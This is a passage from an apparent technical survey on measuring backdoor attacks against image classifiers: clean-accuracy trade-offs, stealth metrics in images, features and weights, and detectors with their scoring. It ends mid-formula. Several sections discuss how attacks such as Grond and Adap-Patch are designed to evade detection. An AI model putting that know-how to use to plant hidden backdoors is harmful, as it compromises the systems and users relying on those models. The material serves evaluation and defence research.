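Some attacks may lose clean accuracy because they place extra requirements on the training or the weights. WaNet loses almost the same amount on CIFAR-100 at both poisoning rates, so the number of poisoned images is unlikely to be the main cause. Its special training procedure is a more likely cause. Abad and colleagues describe the original version as one in which a tenth of the images carry the warp and the target label, and another fifth carry a noisy warp and their correct labels. DFBA takes over one channel in every layer, which may explain its loss of 3.3 points on Tiny ImageNet.

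### Drawing the trade-off as a curve

A single pair of numbers reflects one choice of settings. To draw a curve, a researcher can:

1. Train the attack at several poisoning rates, with several seeds at each.
2. Plot each rate as a point, with average ASR on the horizontal axis and average clean accuracy on the vertical axis.
3. Connect the points in order of poisoning rate.
4. Add a horizontal line for the matched clean models, with a band for their variation.

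The vertical axis needs a much finer scale than the horizontal one, since a two-point loss is hard to see on a scale from 0 to 100. Trigger strength can be varied instead of the poisoning rate.

Wu and colleagues plot combinations of attack and defence on the same two axes, with the attacker's ideal in the top right corner. Their points come from different methods at one poisoning rate, so they don't show how a single attack trades one measure for the other.

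The results of Tajalli and colleagues on CIFAR-100 provide two points per attack, enough for a rough comparison:

| Attack | 0.3% poisoned: ASR | 0.3% poisoned: clean accuracy | 5% poisoned: ASR | 5% poisoned: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 73.5% | 100% | 72.9% |
| Blend | 88.6% | 73.6% | 99.7% | 72.4% |
| WaNet | 91.7% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 66.8% |
| Adap-Patch | 3.0% | 72.7% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

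Clean accuracies are most fairly compared at a similar ASR. At an ASR just under 100%, clean accuracy is 73.5% for BadNets, 72.4% for Blend and 66.8% for WaNet. BadNets reaches that ASR with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, while the other two use 5%. If the attacks were compared only at 5%, BadNets and Blend would look almost equal. Adap-Patch has a respectable clean accuracy of 72.7%, but its backdoor doesn't work at that setting.

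WaNet on Imagenette shows no trade-off. With more poison, its ASR rises from 61.0% to 97.2% and its clean accuracy from 79.1% to 86.6%. Each result comes from a single run of an unstable attack, so several more seeds would be needed before trying to explain the pattern.

### Losses within a single class

A backdoor can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing average accuracy. With *K* classes of equal size, a loss of *d* points in one class lowers the average by *d*/*K*. The table shows the effect of a ten-point loss in the target class.

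| Dataset | Test images in the class | Extra mistakes | Drop in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 point |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 5 | 0.05 points |
| ImageNet-1K | 50 | 5 | 0.01 points |

Clean-label attacks are the most likely to lower accuracy on the target class, because they alter only pictures of that class. Zeng and colleagues therefore report target-class accuracy as a third score. On CIFAR-10, three older clean-label attacks reached an ASR above 90% when 70% of the target class was poisoned. At that rate, target-class accuracy fell from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. The nine-point loss lowers overall accuracy by only 0.9 points, but anyone comparing the classes could see it. A network poisoned with 25 pictures altered by their Narcissus attack had a target-class accuracy of 94.1%, compared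 with 93.6% for the clean network.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues may be a more extreme case. A network backdoored with a clean-label attack classified a clean sample of CIFAR-10 training images with 99% accuracy at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. At 10%, the attacker has altered every training image of the target class. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a poorer fit to clean images in general, but it could also mean that the network no longer recognised most unaltered images of that class. Per-class accuracy would show which explanation is right.

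Target-class accuracy can also miss damage. If a model starts labelling 1% of the test images in each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes as airplanes, accuracy on airplanes doesn't change. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model mistakes each class for another, would show the 90 extra errors. BackdoorBench includes a tool for this.

Accuracy on a single class is noisier than the average over all classes. For a class with 50 test images and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is about 11 points either way, so even a ten-point loss could be chance. Zeng and colleagues report target-class accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% on Tiny ImageNet, where one image changes a class's accuracy by two points. Researchers who look for the largest loss among 100 or 1,000 classes will also find some large losses by chance. Comparing two clean networks class by class shows how large those losses usually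 are.

Some recent papers on defences report results by class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares the results for each class with those of a clean model on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes a repaired CIFAR-100 network whose overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points while its worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points.

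The choice of target class may also affect average clean accuracy. In *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), clean accuracy on GTSRB ranged from 81.3% to 86.3% across five target classes, while ASR varied by less than four points. Some of that spread may come from retraining. A paper that tests only one target class would not show this variation.

### Confidence on clean images

A model can keep its accuracy while its probabilities become less reliable. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 90%, about 90% of them are right. Direct measurements of calibration in backdoored image classifiers seem rare.

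*Confidence Matters* (2022) reports that as the poisoning rate rose, clean accuracy and the model's confidence on clean training images stayed fairly stable, while its confidence on poisoned training images increased. This suggests that poisoning does not greatly change confidence on clean images. But networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so calibration needs a separate test on new images.

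### What a user would notice

An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged, and many users would also miss a moderate drop. With 500 test images, a measured accuracy of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way, wide enough to cover WaNet's drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Users rarely have a matched clean model either. WaNet's 66.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 6.5 points below that of its clean counterpart but close to the 66.48% that Wu and colleagues measured for a clean VGG19-BN. A user who knew only that published figure would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

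A model's weights can provide evidence of a backdoor that its clean accuracy does not. On Imagenette, the DFBA network's clean accuracy was within 0.1 points of the clean network's. But Tajalli and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on each channel's sensitivity, and the highest value in the DFBA network was 3.5 times the highest in the clean one. This calculation requires only the weights, not the trigger or any test images.

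## Measuring stealth in images, features and weights

When an attack paper calls a backdoor stealthy, it may mean any of four things:

- The trigger is hard to see in the image.
- Triggered images look ordinary in the model's features, the numbers that a network computes from an image just before choosing a class.
- No part of the weights stands out.
- A particular defence failed to find or remove the backdoor.

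An attack can be stealthy in one of these respects but not in another. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet as stealthy in the image but not in the features, and Adap-Blend as stealthy in the features but not in the image. They also found that only 9 of the 183 defence papers they reviewed report anything about the stealth of the attacks tested.

An attack can evade one defence and fail against another, as the earlier results for Adap-Patch and WaNet show. Tajalli and colleagues therefore measure footprints directly and use ten defences only as a check. Each defence's results tended to follow the footprint it relies on, so feature measures were most informative about detectors that inspect features. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

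### Changes to the image

Image measures compare a picture with the same picture after the attacker has added the trigger. The simplest ones work directly on the colour values, of which a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The total change (ℓ1) adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- The largest change (ℓ∞) is the biggest change to any one value.
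- The mean squared error (MSE) squares every change and takes the average.
- The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

The formula for PSNR is 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE). Tajalli and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.00264 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, which gives:

1. 1 / 0.00264 = 378.8
2. log₁₀(378.8) = 2.578
3. 10 × 2.578 = 25.8 dB

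Each 10 dB increase in PSNR corresponds to a tenfold decrease in MSE. Bpp has a PSNR of 40.5 dB, so its MSE is about 29 times smaller than that of BadNets. Because PSNR is calculated from MSE, reporting both provides no more evidence than reporting one.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. If *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average brightness of a window in each picture, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ the standard deviations, and *σ*₁₂ the covariance (how closely the two patterns vary together), then:

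SSIM = [(2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*₁)(2*σ*₁₂ + *c*₂)] / [(*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*₁)(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *c*₂)]

The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by a number close to zero. The picture's score is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a network trained on photographs and compares the network's responses layer by layer, so identical pictures score 0. Its designers fitted the weight of each difference to people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

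The table shows six of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, as measured by Tajalli and colleagues.

| Attack | Total change | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.2 | 0.811 | 25.8 dB | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Blend | 230 | 0.191 | 21.0 dB | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 0.173 | 31.5 dB | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| DFST | 487 | 0.489 | 14.0 dB | 0.719 | 0.1650 |
| Grond | 87.6 | 0.035 | 30.7 dB | 0.934 | 0.0029 |
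| DFBA | 13.5 | 0.844 | 25.3 dB | 0.992 | 0.0017 |

Among these six, BadNets has the smallest total change, Grond the smallest maximum change to any single value, WaNet the best PSNR, and DFBA the best SSIM and LPIPS. An author could present any of these four as the least visible by choosing which metric to report. BadNets does well on total change because its patch alters very few values. It alters those values a lot, though, and anyone looking at the corner of the picture would see the patch.

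Adap-Patch also uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training. On CIFAR-10, its PSNR is 28.7 dB for the training images and 18.2 dB for the test images, so the MSE is roughly ten times higher at test time.

### What people notice

Wu and colleagues assessed stealth in BackdoorBench with seven image-quality measures and concluded that most attacks are stealthy. One of them, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the set of poisoned pictures with a set of clean pictures from the target class. This is an odd choice for dirty-label attacks, which poison pictures from other classes, because pictures of frogs differ from pictures of airplanes even without a trigger.

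In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses on pictures from 20 attacks and scored the pictures with 24 image measures. They found that most of the attacks made changes that people could see. Some of the measures were a useful guide, but people often noticed changes that had scored well. Half of the 20 attacks were adversarial perturbations against ordinary networks, so the result isn't specific to backdoors.

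A few attack papers include their own human tests. Nguyen and Tran explained to 40 people how WaNet and earlier attacks work, then asked them to judge whether each of 50 traffic signs was genuine. Half of the signs had a trigger. For WaNet, the participants were wrong 28% of the time, four times the highest rate for an earlier attack. On the triggered signs alone they were wrong 38.6% of the time, which Nguyen and Tran call not far from the 50% expected from guessing. WaNet was hard to spot, but this comparison overstates its stealth. The overall error rate implies that participants were wrong on about 17% of the clean signs, and they judged 72% of all the signs correctly, much better than chance.

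*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a stronger result. Twenty participants, briefed on typical triggers, did no better than guessing when they tried to pick the poisoned picture out of groups of five. Guessing is wrong 80% of the time in this test and 50% of the time in WaNet's, so the two papers' "fooling rates" can't be compared directly.

Volunteers in *Megatron* (2024), which presents an attack on vision transformers, rated how similar each poisoned picture was to the original shown beside it. More than half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9 out of 5. Small differences are easier to spot side by side, so the test is demanding in that respect. But it measured similarity to the originals, which someone checking a training set would rarely have.

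Visible triggers can also go unnoticed if they suit the picture. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses ordinary objects, such as a harness, as triggers. Its human test mixed ten poisoned pictures containing a harness with ten ordinary pictures that already had one, so participants couldn't identify the poisoned pictures just by looking for a harness. The paper concludes that the trigger is stealthy, even though adding an object changes many pixels and would probably give a poor PSNR. But the clean pictures used for the competing attacks weren't chosen to contain anything resembling those attacks' triggers, which probably made those attacks easier to spot.

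Image scores can also change when the picture looks the same. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used 12,227 original pictures, each paired with two distorted versions. People had agreed unanimously on which version was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu added faint perturbations to the closer version until a measure ranked it as the more distant one. Every measure they tested was vulnerable, including LPIPS. In one example, a perturbation fainter than Bpp's trigger reversed the LPIPS ranking. Its root mean squared error was 2.10 on the 0–255 scale, or a PSNR of about 42 dB.

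A backdoor attacker would want the opposite, a good score for a visible trigger. The experiment shows that optimising against these scores can make them differ from human judgement, but it doesn't directly test the attacker's case.

### Traces in the features

A ResNet18 reduces each picture to 512 features before its last layer. If triggered pictures form their own cluster in this feature space, a defender may be able to separate them from the clean ones, even if the trigger is invisible.

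The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. For one picture, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, *s* is 3/5, or 0.6. The average of *s* over all pictures is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Tajalli and colleagues use the clean and poisoned training pictures as the two groups.

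The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the points of one group would have to move to match the other group. It is easy to compute when each point is a single number, because you can sort both lists, pair them off and average the differences. For 1, 2, 4 and 2, 4, 9, the differences are 1, 2 and 5, so the distance is 2.67. The sliced-Wasserstein distance projects the features onto several lines, so that each picture has one number per line, and combines the distances computed on each line. Tajalli and colleagues use a version that chooses lines whose directions help distinguish the classes. This distance has no upper limit, and zero means no difference.

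The silhouette score and the sliced-Wasserstein distance can lead to sharply different conclusions about stealth. On CIFAR-10, BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate had a silhouette score of 0.507, while Adap-Patch at 0.3% had a score of 0.050, which suggests that Adap-Patch's poisoned images blend in almost completely. But the two attacks had almost the same sliced-Wasserstein distance, 2.01 for BadNets and 1.91 for Adap-Patch. Reducing the BadNets poisoning rate to 0.3% lowered its silhouette score to 0.355 but raised its sliced-Wasserstein distance to 2.54.

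The silhouette score treats all poisoned pictures as a single group, which is a weakness when they form subgroups by original class, as WaNet's do. Tajalli and colleagues therefore add a class-specific overlap score, which compares each subgroup with the clean pictures of the target class. The score is the sum of the two groups' spreads divided by the distance between their centres, averaged over the original classes. A higher score means more overlap and therefore a smaller footprint.

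### Traces in the weights

Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, and each channel responds to a particular kind of pattern. A backdoor that depends on a few channels is a good target for pruning.

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how much the trigger changes a channel's output. If *f*ₖ(*x*) is the output of channel *k* for image *x*, and *T*(*x*) is the same image with the trigger, then TACₖ is the average of ‖*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*T*(*x*))‖₂ over a set of clean images. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences.

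The channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) is an upper limit on a channel's sensitivity to changes in its input. If the bound is 6, the channel's output can change by at most six times as much as its input. A high bound doesn't show that the channel is related to a trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues report the highest bound in the network. On CIFAR-10, it was 6.09 for a clean ResNet18, 6.59 for BadNets and 6.33 for WaNet, both at 5% poisoning. Differences this small mean little, because the bound typically varied by about 17% between training runs. In their five-seed test, the rankings of the four attacks under this measure were essentially unrelated across seeds (average rank correlation −0.07).

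DFBA stands out by comparison, with a bound of 17.8 and a TAC of 413, against 3.90 for BadNets. Because it relies on one channel per layer, it shows up in the maximum over channels, but averaging can hide it. Tajalli and colleagues also tried a combined score, the TAC–UCLC product (TUP). For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they divided the backdoored model's TAC by a clean model's TAC for the same trigger, then multiplied the result by the channel's bound. They averaged these values over the layer. On CIFAR-10, DFBA scored 10.2, lower than BadNets at 16.2.

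Grond's highest bound on CIFAR-10 was 3.60, well below the clean network's. Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as ideal, so they count this as a very small footprint. But a footprint is a difference from a clean model, and a defender who knows what clean networks look like might also notice an unusually low bound.

### Ten attacks across the three spaces

To combine measures with different units, Tajalli and colleagues converted each result into a percentile within its dataset, with 0 for the smallest footprint and 1 for the largest. They then averaged the percentiles for each attack.

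| Attack | Images | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Bpp | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Bpp is the stealthiest attack in the images, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Bpp is also among the least stealthy in the weights.

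Tajalli and colleagues then checked whether different measures ranked the attacks in the same order, using 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. A rank correlation of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The first column of results averages the correlations calculated within each dataset, and the other two columns treat all 76 combinations as one sample.

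| Measures compared | Within datasets | Pooled | 95% interval for pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and image | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature and feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weight and weight | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Image and feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image and weight | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature and weight | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

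A good image score is therefore almost no evidence of stealth in the features. The correlation of −0.28 between image and weight measures suggests a trade-off, in which fainter triggers leave stronger traces in the weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues propose that this could be because a model needs more prominent internal features to respond to a very small change in the image. But there are only ten attacks and the pooled interval includes zero, so the trade-off isn't established.

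The evidence that the measures aren't interchangeable is stronger. On average, the pooled correlation is 0.50 higher between measures of the same space than between measures of different spaces, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.62. Some of that gap comes from near-duplicates such as MSE and PSNR. After Tajalli and colleagues removed three derived measures, the gap fell to 0.35, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.52.

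### Backdoors that the model never learned

A failed attack can look extremely stealthy. If a network hasn't learned the backdoor, adding the trigger to an image barely changes the image's features and doesn't strongly activate any channel.

Attacks can score as stealthier when their backdoors are weaker, as Bpp did on Imagenette. At 5% poisoning, it had an ASR of 73.6%, a sliced-Wasserstein distance of 1.34 and a TAC of 59.2. At 0.3%, the distance fell to 0.040 and the TAC to 0.394, but the ASR was only 1.0%. The same pattern appeared across training runs of WaNet, where TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with the weakest backdoors and 8.9 to 9.6 in the other three.

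Image measures don't have this problem, because the trigger changes the picture by the same amount whether or not the model has learned it.

Tajalli and colleagues repeated their analysis without the failed attacks. Requiring an ASR of at least 60% left 61 of the 76 combinations, and requiring 80% left 51. Bpp still had the smallest footprint in images, Adap-Patch in features and Grond in weights. With the 60% threshold, the pooled correlation between feature and weight measures fell from +0.35 to +0.29, so failed attacks may account for a little of the correlation.

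The stricter threshold left only one combination each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so Tajalli and colleagues compared their 15 CIFAR-10 runs of each attack with 28 models backdoored with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Bpp. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest among the 28 models was 0.37. Grond's channel bounds ranged from 3.44 to 4.60, while the lowest among the 28 was 6.04. On sliced-Wasserstein distance and TAC, the values for both attacks overlapped with those for the other four.

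The comparison for Adap-Patch isn't quite fair, because Adap-Patch used 0.3% poisoning and the 28 models used 5%. In the main results, reducing the rate to 0.3% lowered Blend's silhouette score from 0.473 to 0.276, so part of Adap-Patch's advantage probably comes from the lower rate. Narcissus at 0.3% had a silhouette score of −0.007 on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 98.9%, which is at least as good as Adap-Patch's result.

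Even among attacks that pass an ASR threshold, those with an ASR close to 100% tend to leave larger footprints in features and weights than those around 80%. Comparing footprints at a similar ASR would be fairer than comparing all attacks above the threshold.

### The disagreement over Grond

Xu, Liu and colleagues list their own attack, Grond, as the only one they tested that is stealthy in images, features and weights. Abad and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2025 survey, citing the Grond paper. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks and found Grond the most balanced, but it was still near the 42nd percentile in its worst space, images.

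Part of the disagreement is about what "stealthy" requires. Xu, Liu and colleagues base their claim of image stealth on example pictures and a limit on the perturbation, normally 8 out of 255 for each colour value. Grond's 42nd-percentile ranking is relative to nine other attacks, several of which were designed to change pictures very little, so it doesn't show that anyone would notice Grond's trigger. Neither group tested the pictures on people.

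The claim about features is weaker. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that stealth in the features follows from stealth in the images and weights. They support this with plots of a related loss and of the features, the latter at a 0.5% poisoning rate. At 5% on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.435 for Grond, not far below the 0.507 of BadNets. Grond's class-specific overlap score was 0.868 at 5% and 5.81 at 0.3%, so its poisoned images seem to blend in well only when there are few of them.

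Grond does best in the weights, but its training uses the channel bound to find and weaken conspicuous channels, so it was designed to produce a low bound. Grond's 15 runs overlapped with the comparison models on TAC, which the training doesn't target directly. A later section covers tests of whether Grond survives removal methods, which provide separate evidence.

The Grond paper's four authors all worked on the survey too, so the survey's statement adds little independent support. Two of them, Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek, also co-wrote the footprint study. This is no obvious reason to doubt the less favourable result, since any bias would more likely favour Grond, but a measurement by an unrelated group would still be useful.

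### Dependence on the embedding, the layer and the network

Tajalli and colleagues calculated the silhouette and class-specific overlap scores after compressing the 512 features into a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together but doesn't preserve distances. t-SNE's results vary with the random seed, and the overlap scores typically changed by 12% to 14% between runs. Rankings based on the maps agreed only moderately with those based on the original features, with correlations of 0.52 on CIFAR-10, 0.53 on CIFAR-100 and 0.84 on Imagenette. These silhouette scores can't be compared with those from papers that used a different map or none.

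In this study, TAC and TUP cover only the last convolutional layer, so they can miss a backdoor that relies mainly on earlier layers.

Stealth measurements cover transformers poorly. The channel bound applies to convolutional channels, which a transformer's attention layers don't have, and Tajalli and colleagues report no weight measurements for ViT-Small. For transformers, Xu, Liu and colleagues devised a substitute that treats each attention head as a unit. Feature rankings on ViT-Small also agreed less with those on ResNet18 (rank correlation 0.35) than the rankings on VGG16 did (0.73). This is probably partly because WaNet and Bpp barely work on ViT-Small.

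Most of these measures are also unavailable to a defender, because all except the channel bound require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. A large footprint shows that a trace exists, but a defender without that information may still be unable to find it.

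## Testing a stealth claim against detectors

A detector has to work without access to the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. It checks training images, finished models or incoming images for a sign that backdoors tend to leave, and flags any that show it.

Every detector relies on an assumption about what backdoors look like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that finding backdoored examples is an ill-defined task without such an assumption. For example, a small mark that appears only on pictures labelled "airplane" could be a trigger or an airline's logo, and it's impossible to tell which from the pictures alone.

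### Detectors for training images

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE need the whole training set, its labels, and a network trained on it. They examine the network's features one labelled class at a time. If the airplane class contains 300 mislabelled pictures with a patch, the network may represent them differently from real airplanes.

Activation Clustering compresses the features and splits each class into two groups. A clear split suggests that the class contains poisoned images.

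Spectral Signatures, from 2018, is one of the oldest backdoor defences. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average feature vector *μ* of the images with that label.
2. Find the direction *v* in which the features vary most.
3. Give each image with features *h* the score ((*h* − *μ*) · *v*)².
4. Remove the images with the highest scores.

The defender decides in advance how many images to remove, based on a guess at how many are poisoned, so the method removes images even from a clean training set.

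Poisoned images can distort the average and spread that Spectral Signatures relies on. SPECTRE estimates both with statistics less affected by outliers, and rescales the features before scoring them.

All three methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean images are separated in the model's feature space. Qi and colleagues confirmed that this holds for a diverse set of earlier attacks, but also showed that it can fail, and that detectors built on it then perform poorly. Their result is evidence against relying on that assumption alone, but it doesn't show that the poisoned images are undetectable by other means.

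Confusion Training (CT), a later detector, trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt the connection between a picture's content and its label, but not the connection between a trigger and the target class. CT then flags the suspect images whose labels the network still predicts. The defender needs some clean images and control over training.

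Xu, Liu and colleagues tested CT on CIFAR-10 with 150 images poisoned by Adap-Patch. CT caught 86 of them, or 57%, while the best of the four detectors in the earlier test by Qi and colleagues caught 10%. It also flagged 3,825 of the 49,850 clean images.

### Detectors for finished models

Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF and BAN need the model's weights and some clean images but not the training set, so defenders can use them against both data poisoning and supply-chain attacks.

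Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. In a model with a patch backdoor, the target class should need a much smaller pattern than the others. Suppose that the pattern sizes for ten classes are 20, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 80. (These numbers are invented.)

1. The median size is 67.
2. The distances from the median are 47, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 13, and their median is 4.5.
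3. Multiplying 4.5 by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 6.7.
4. The smallest pattern is 47 / 6.7, or about 7, of these units below the median.

The usual threshold is 2, so Neural Cleanse would flag this model. The method works less well when the trigger changes the whole image or differs between images, because such a backdoor may not produce one unusually small pattern.

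BTI-DBF trains a small network to alter clean images so that the features that seem to serve a backdoor change but the ordinary features do not. BAN instead adds noise to the model's weights, chosen to activate a possible backdoor without a trigger. Both avoid a separate search for every class, which would mean 1,000 searches on ImageNet-1K.

### Detectors for incoming images

STRIP blends an incoming image with several clean ones and examines the model's class probabilities for each blend. Blends of an ordinary image should produce varied, uncertain predictions, while a strong trigger may keep forcing the target class. STRIP measures uncertainty with entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each class, and consistently low entropy across the blends suggests a trigger. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.49 bits, while probabilities of 0.98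 and 0.02 have only 0.14 bits.

SCALE-UP multiplies the image's pixel values by increasing factors and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. IBD-PSC scales some of the model's weights instead of the image. Both flag an image as suspicious if its prediction is unusually stable.

The table summarises the access that each detector requires.

| What it inspects | Detector | What the defender needs |
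|---|---|---|
| Training images | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE | The training set with labels, and a network trained on it |
| Training images | CT | The training set, control over training, and clean images |
| Finished models | Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF, BAN | The weights and clean images |
| Incoming images | STRIP | The model's probabilities and clean images |
| Incoming images | SCALE-UP | The model's predicted classes |
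| Incoming images | IBD-PSC | The weights and clean images |

A stealth claim should rest on tests against detectors that the defender could run. DFBA, for instance, poisons no data, so finding no poisoned images with Spectral Signatures is not evidence that the attack is stealthy.

### Scores for detectors that flag images

For such a detector, the true positive rate is the share of poisoned or triggered images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Both are needed, because a detector that flags every image has a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

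Most detectors give each image a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds, with 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

Xu, Liu and colleagues report all three numbers for two detectors of incoming images on backdoored models:

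| Attack | SCALE-UP: true positives | SCALE-UP: false positives | SCALE-UP: AUC | IBD-PSC: true positives | IBD-PSC: false positives | IBD-PSC: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.9% | 32.9% | 0.763 | 100% | 7.9% | 0.9996 |
| Blend | 99.3% | 38.7% | 0.868 | 100% | 0.9% | 1.00 |
| Adap-Blend | 68.7% | 19.0% | 0.762 | 54.0% | 11.8% | 0.873 |

SCALE-UP detects 99.3% of images with the Blend trigger, but it also flags many ordinary images. If 10 of 10,000 incoming images had the trigger, it would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 3,870 others, more than most services could reject or check.

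On Adap-Blend, SCALE-UP has a higher true positive rate than IBD-PSC but a lower AUC. SCALE-UP also raises more false alarms at the default thresholds, so comparing only true positive rates would wrongly rank it above IBD-PSC. It is fairer to set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate, such as 5%, on clean images that aren't used in the final test.

Some papers report F1, which combines caught poisoned images (*TP*), false alarms (*FP*) and missed poisoned images (*FN*) as 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). F1 depends on how common poisoned images are. A detector that catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones has an F1 of 0.95 on a test with equal numbers of each. If only 1% of the images are poisoned, the same detector has an F1 of 0.28.

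### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that an attacker has poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and that a detector catches 95% of them with 5% false alarms. The defender removes everything that the detector flags:

1. It flags 0.95 × 500 = 475 poisoned images.
2. It also flags 0.05 × 49,500 = 2,475 clean images.
3. The filtered set has 50,000 − 2,950 = 47,050 images, of which 25 are poisoned.

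Only 16% of the removed images were poisoned, and the poisoning rate has fallen from 1% to 0.05%, or 25 images. Whether that is enough to create a backdoor depends on the attack. In the BackdoorBench results described earlier, BadNets essentially failed with 50 poisoned images, while Blended still worked more than half the time. The remaining 25 are also the poisoned images that the detector scored as most similar to clean ones, rather than a random sample.

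The defender therefore has to retrain the network on the filtered set and measure ASR and clean accuracy again. Training a control network after removing 2,950 images at random would show how much of any loss in clean accuracy comes from having less data.

The CT results of Xu, Liu and colleagues include a real case with 500 poisoned images, along with three others:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Caught | Left | Clean images flagged |
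|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 500 | 0 | 73 |
| Adap-Patch | 500 | 494 | 6 | 570 |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | 86 | 64 | 3,825 |
| Adap-Patch | 2,500 | 1,808 | 692 | 116 |

In the last row, CT caught 72% of the poisoned images but missed 692. That is more than four times the 150 mislabelled images Qi and colleagues used to reach an ASR of 97.5%, so a network retrained on the filtered data could easily still have a working backdoor.

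Abad and colleagues measured ASR after applying defences on CIFAR-100. With Spectral Signatures, ASR averaged 63.5% across their attacks and networks at a 1% poisoning rate and 79.6% at 5%. With SCALE-UP, which filters inputs to the trained model, the averages were 62.4% and 78.0%. They conclude that the backdoor often stays active on the images that such filters miss.

### Scores for detectors that flag models

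A detector that examines finished models produces one result per model, so testing it requires many models. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detection threshold changes. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

For example, suppose four clean models score 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.3, and four backdoored ones score 1.3, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.2. The backdoored model has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. At a threshold of 2, the detector flags three of the backdoored models and one of the clean ones.

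A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false positive rates a user would accept, so the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is worth reporting too. This requires many clean models, because with only 20, the lowest nonzero false positive rate a test can measure is 5%.

A single undetected model is weak evidence of stealth, because a detector that catches 80% of such models still misses one in five. If a detector misses all *n* backdoored models in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true detection rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

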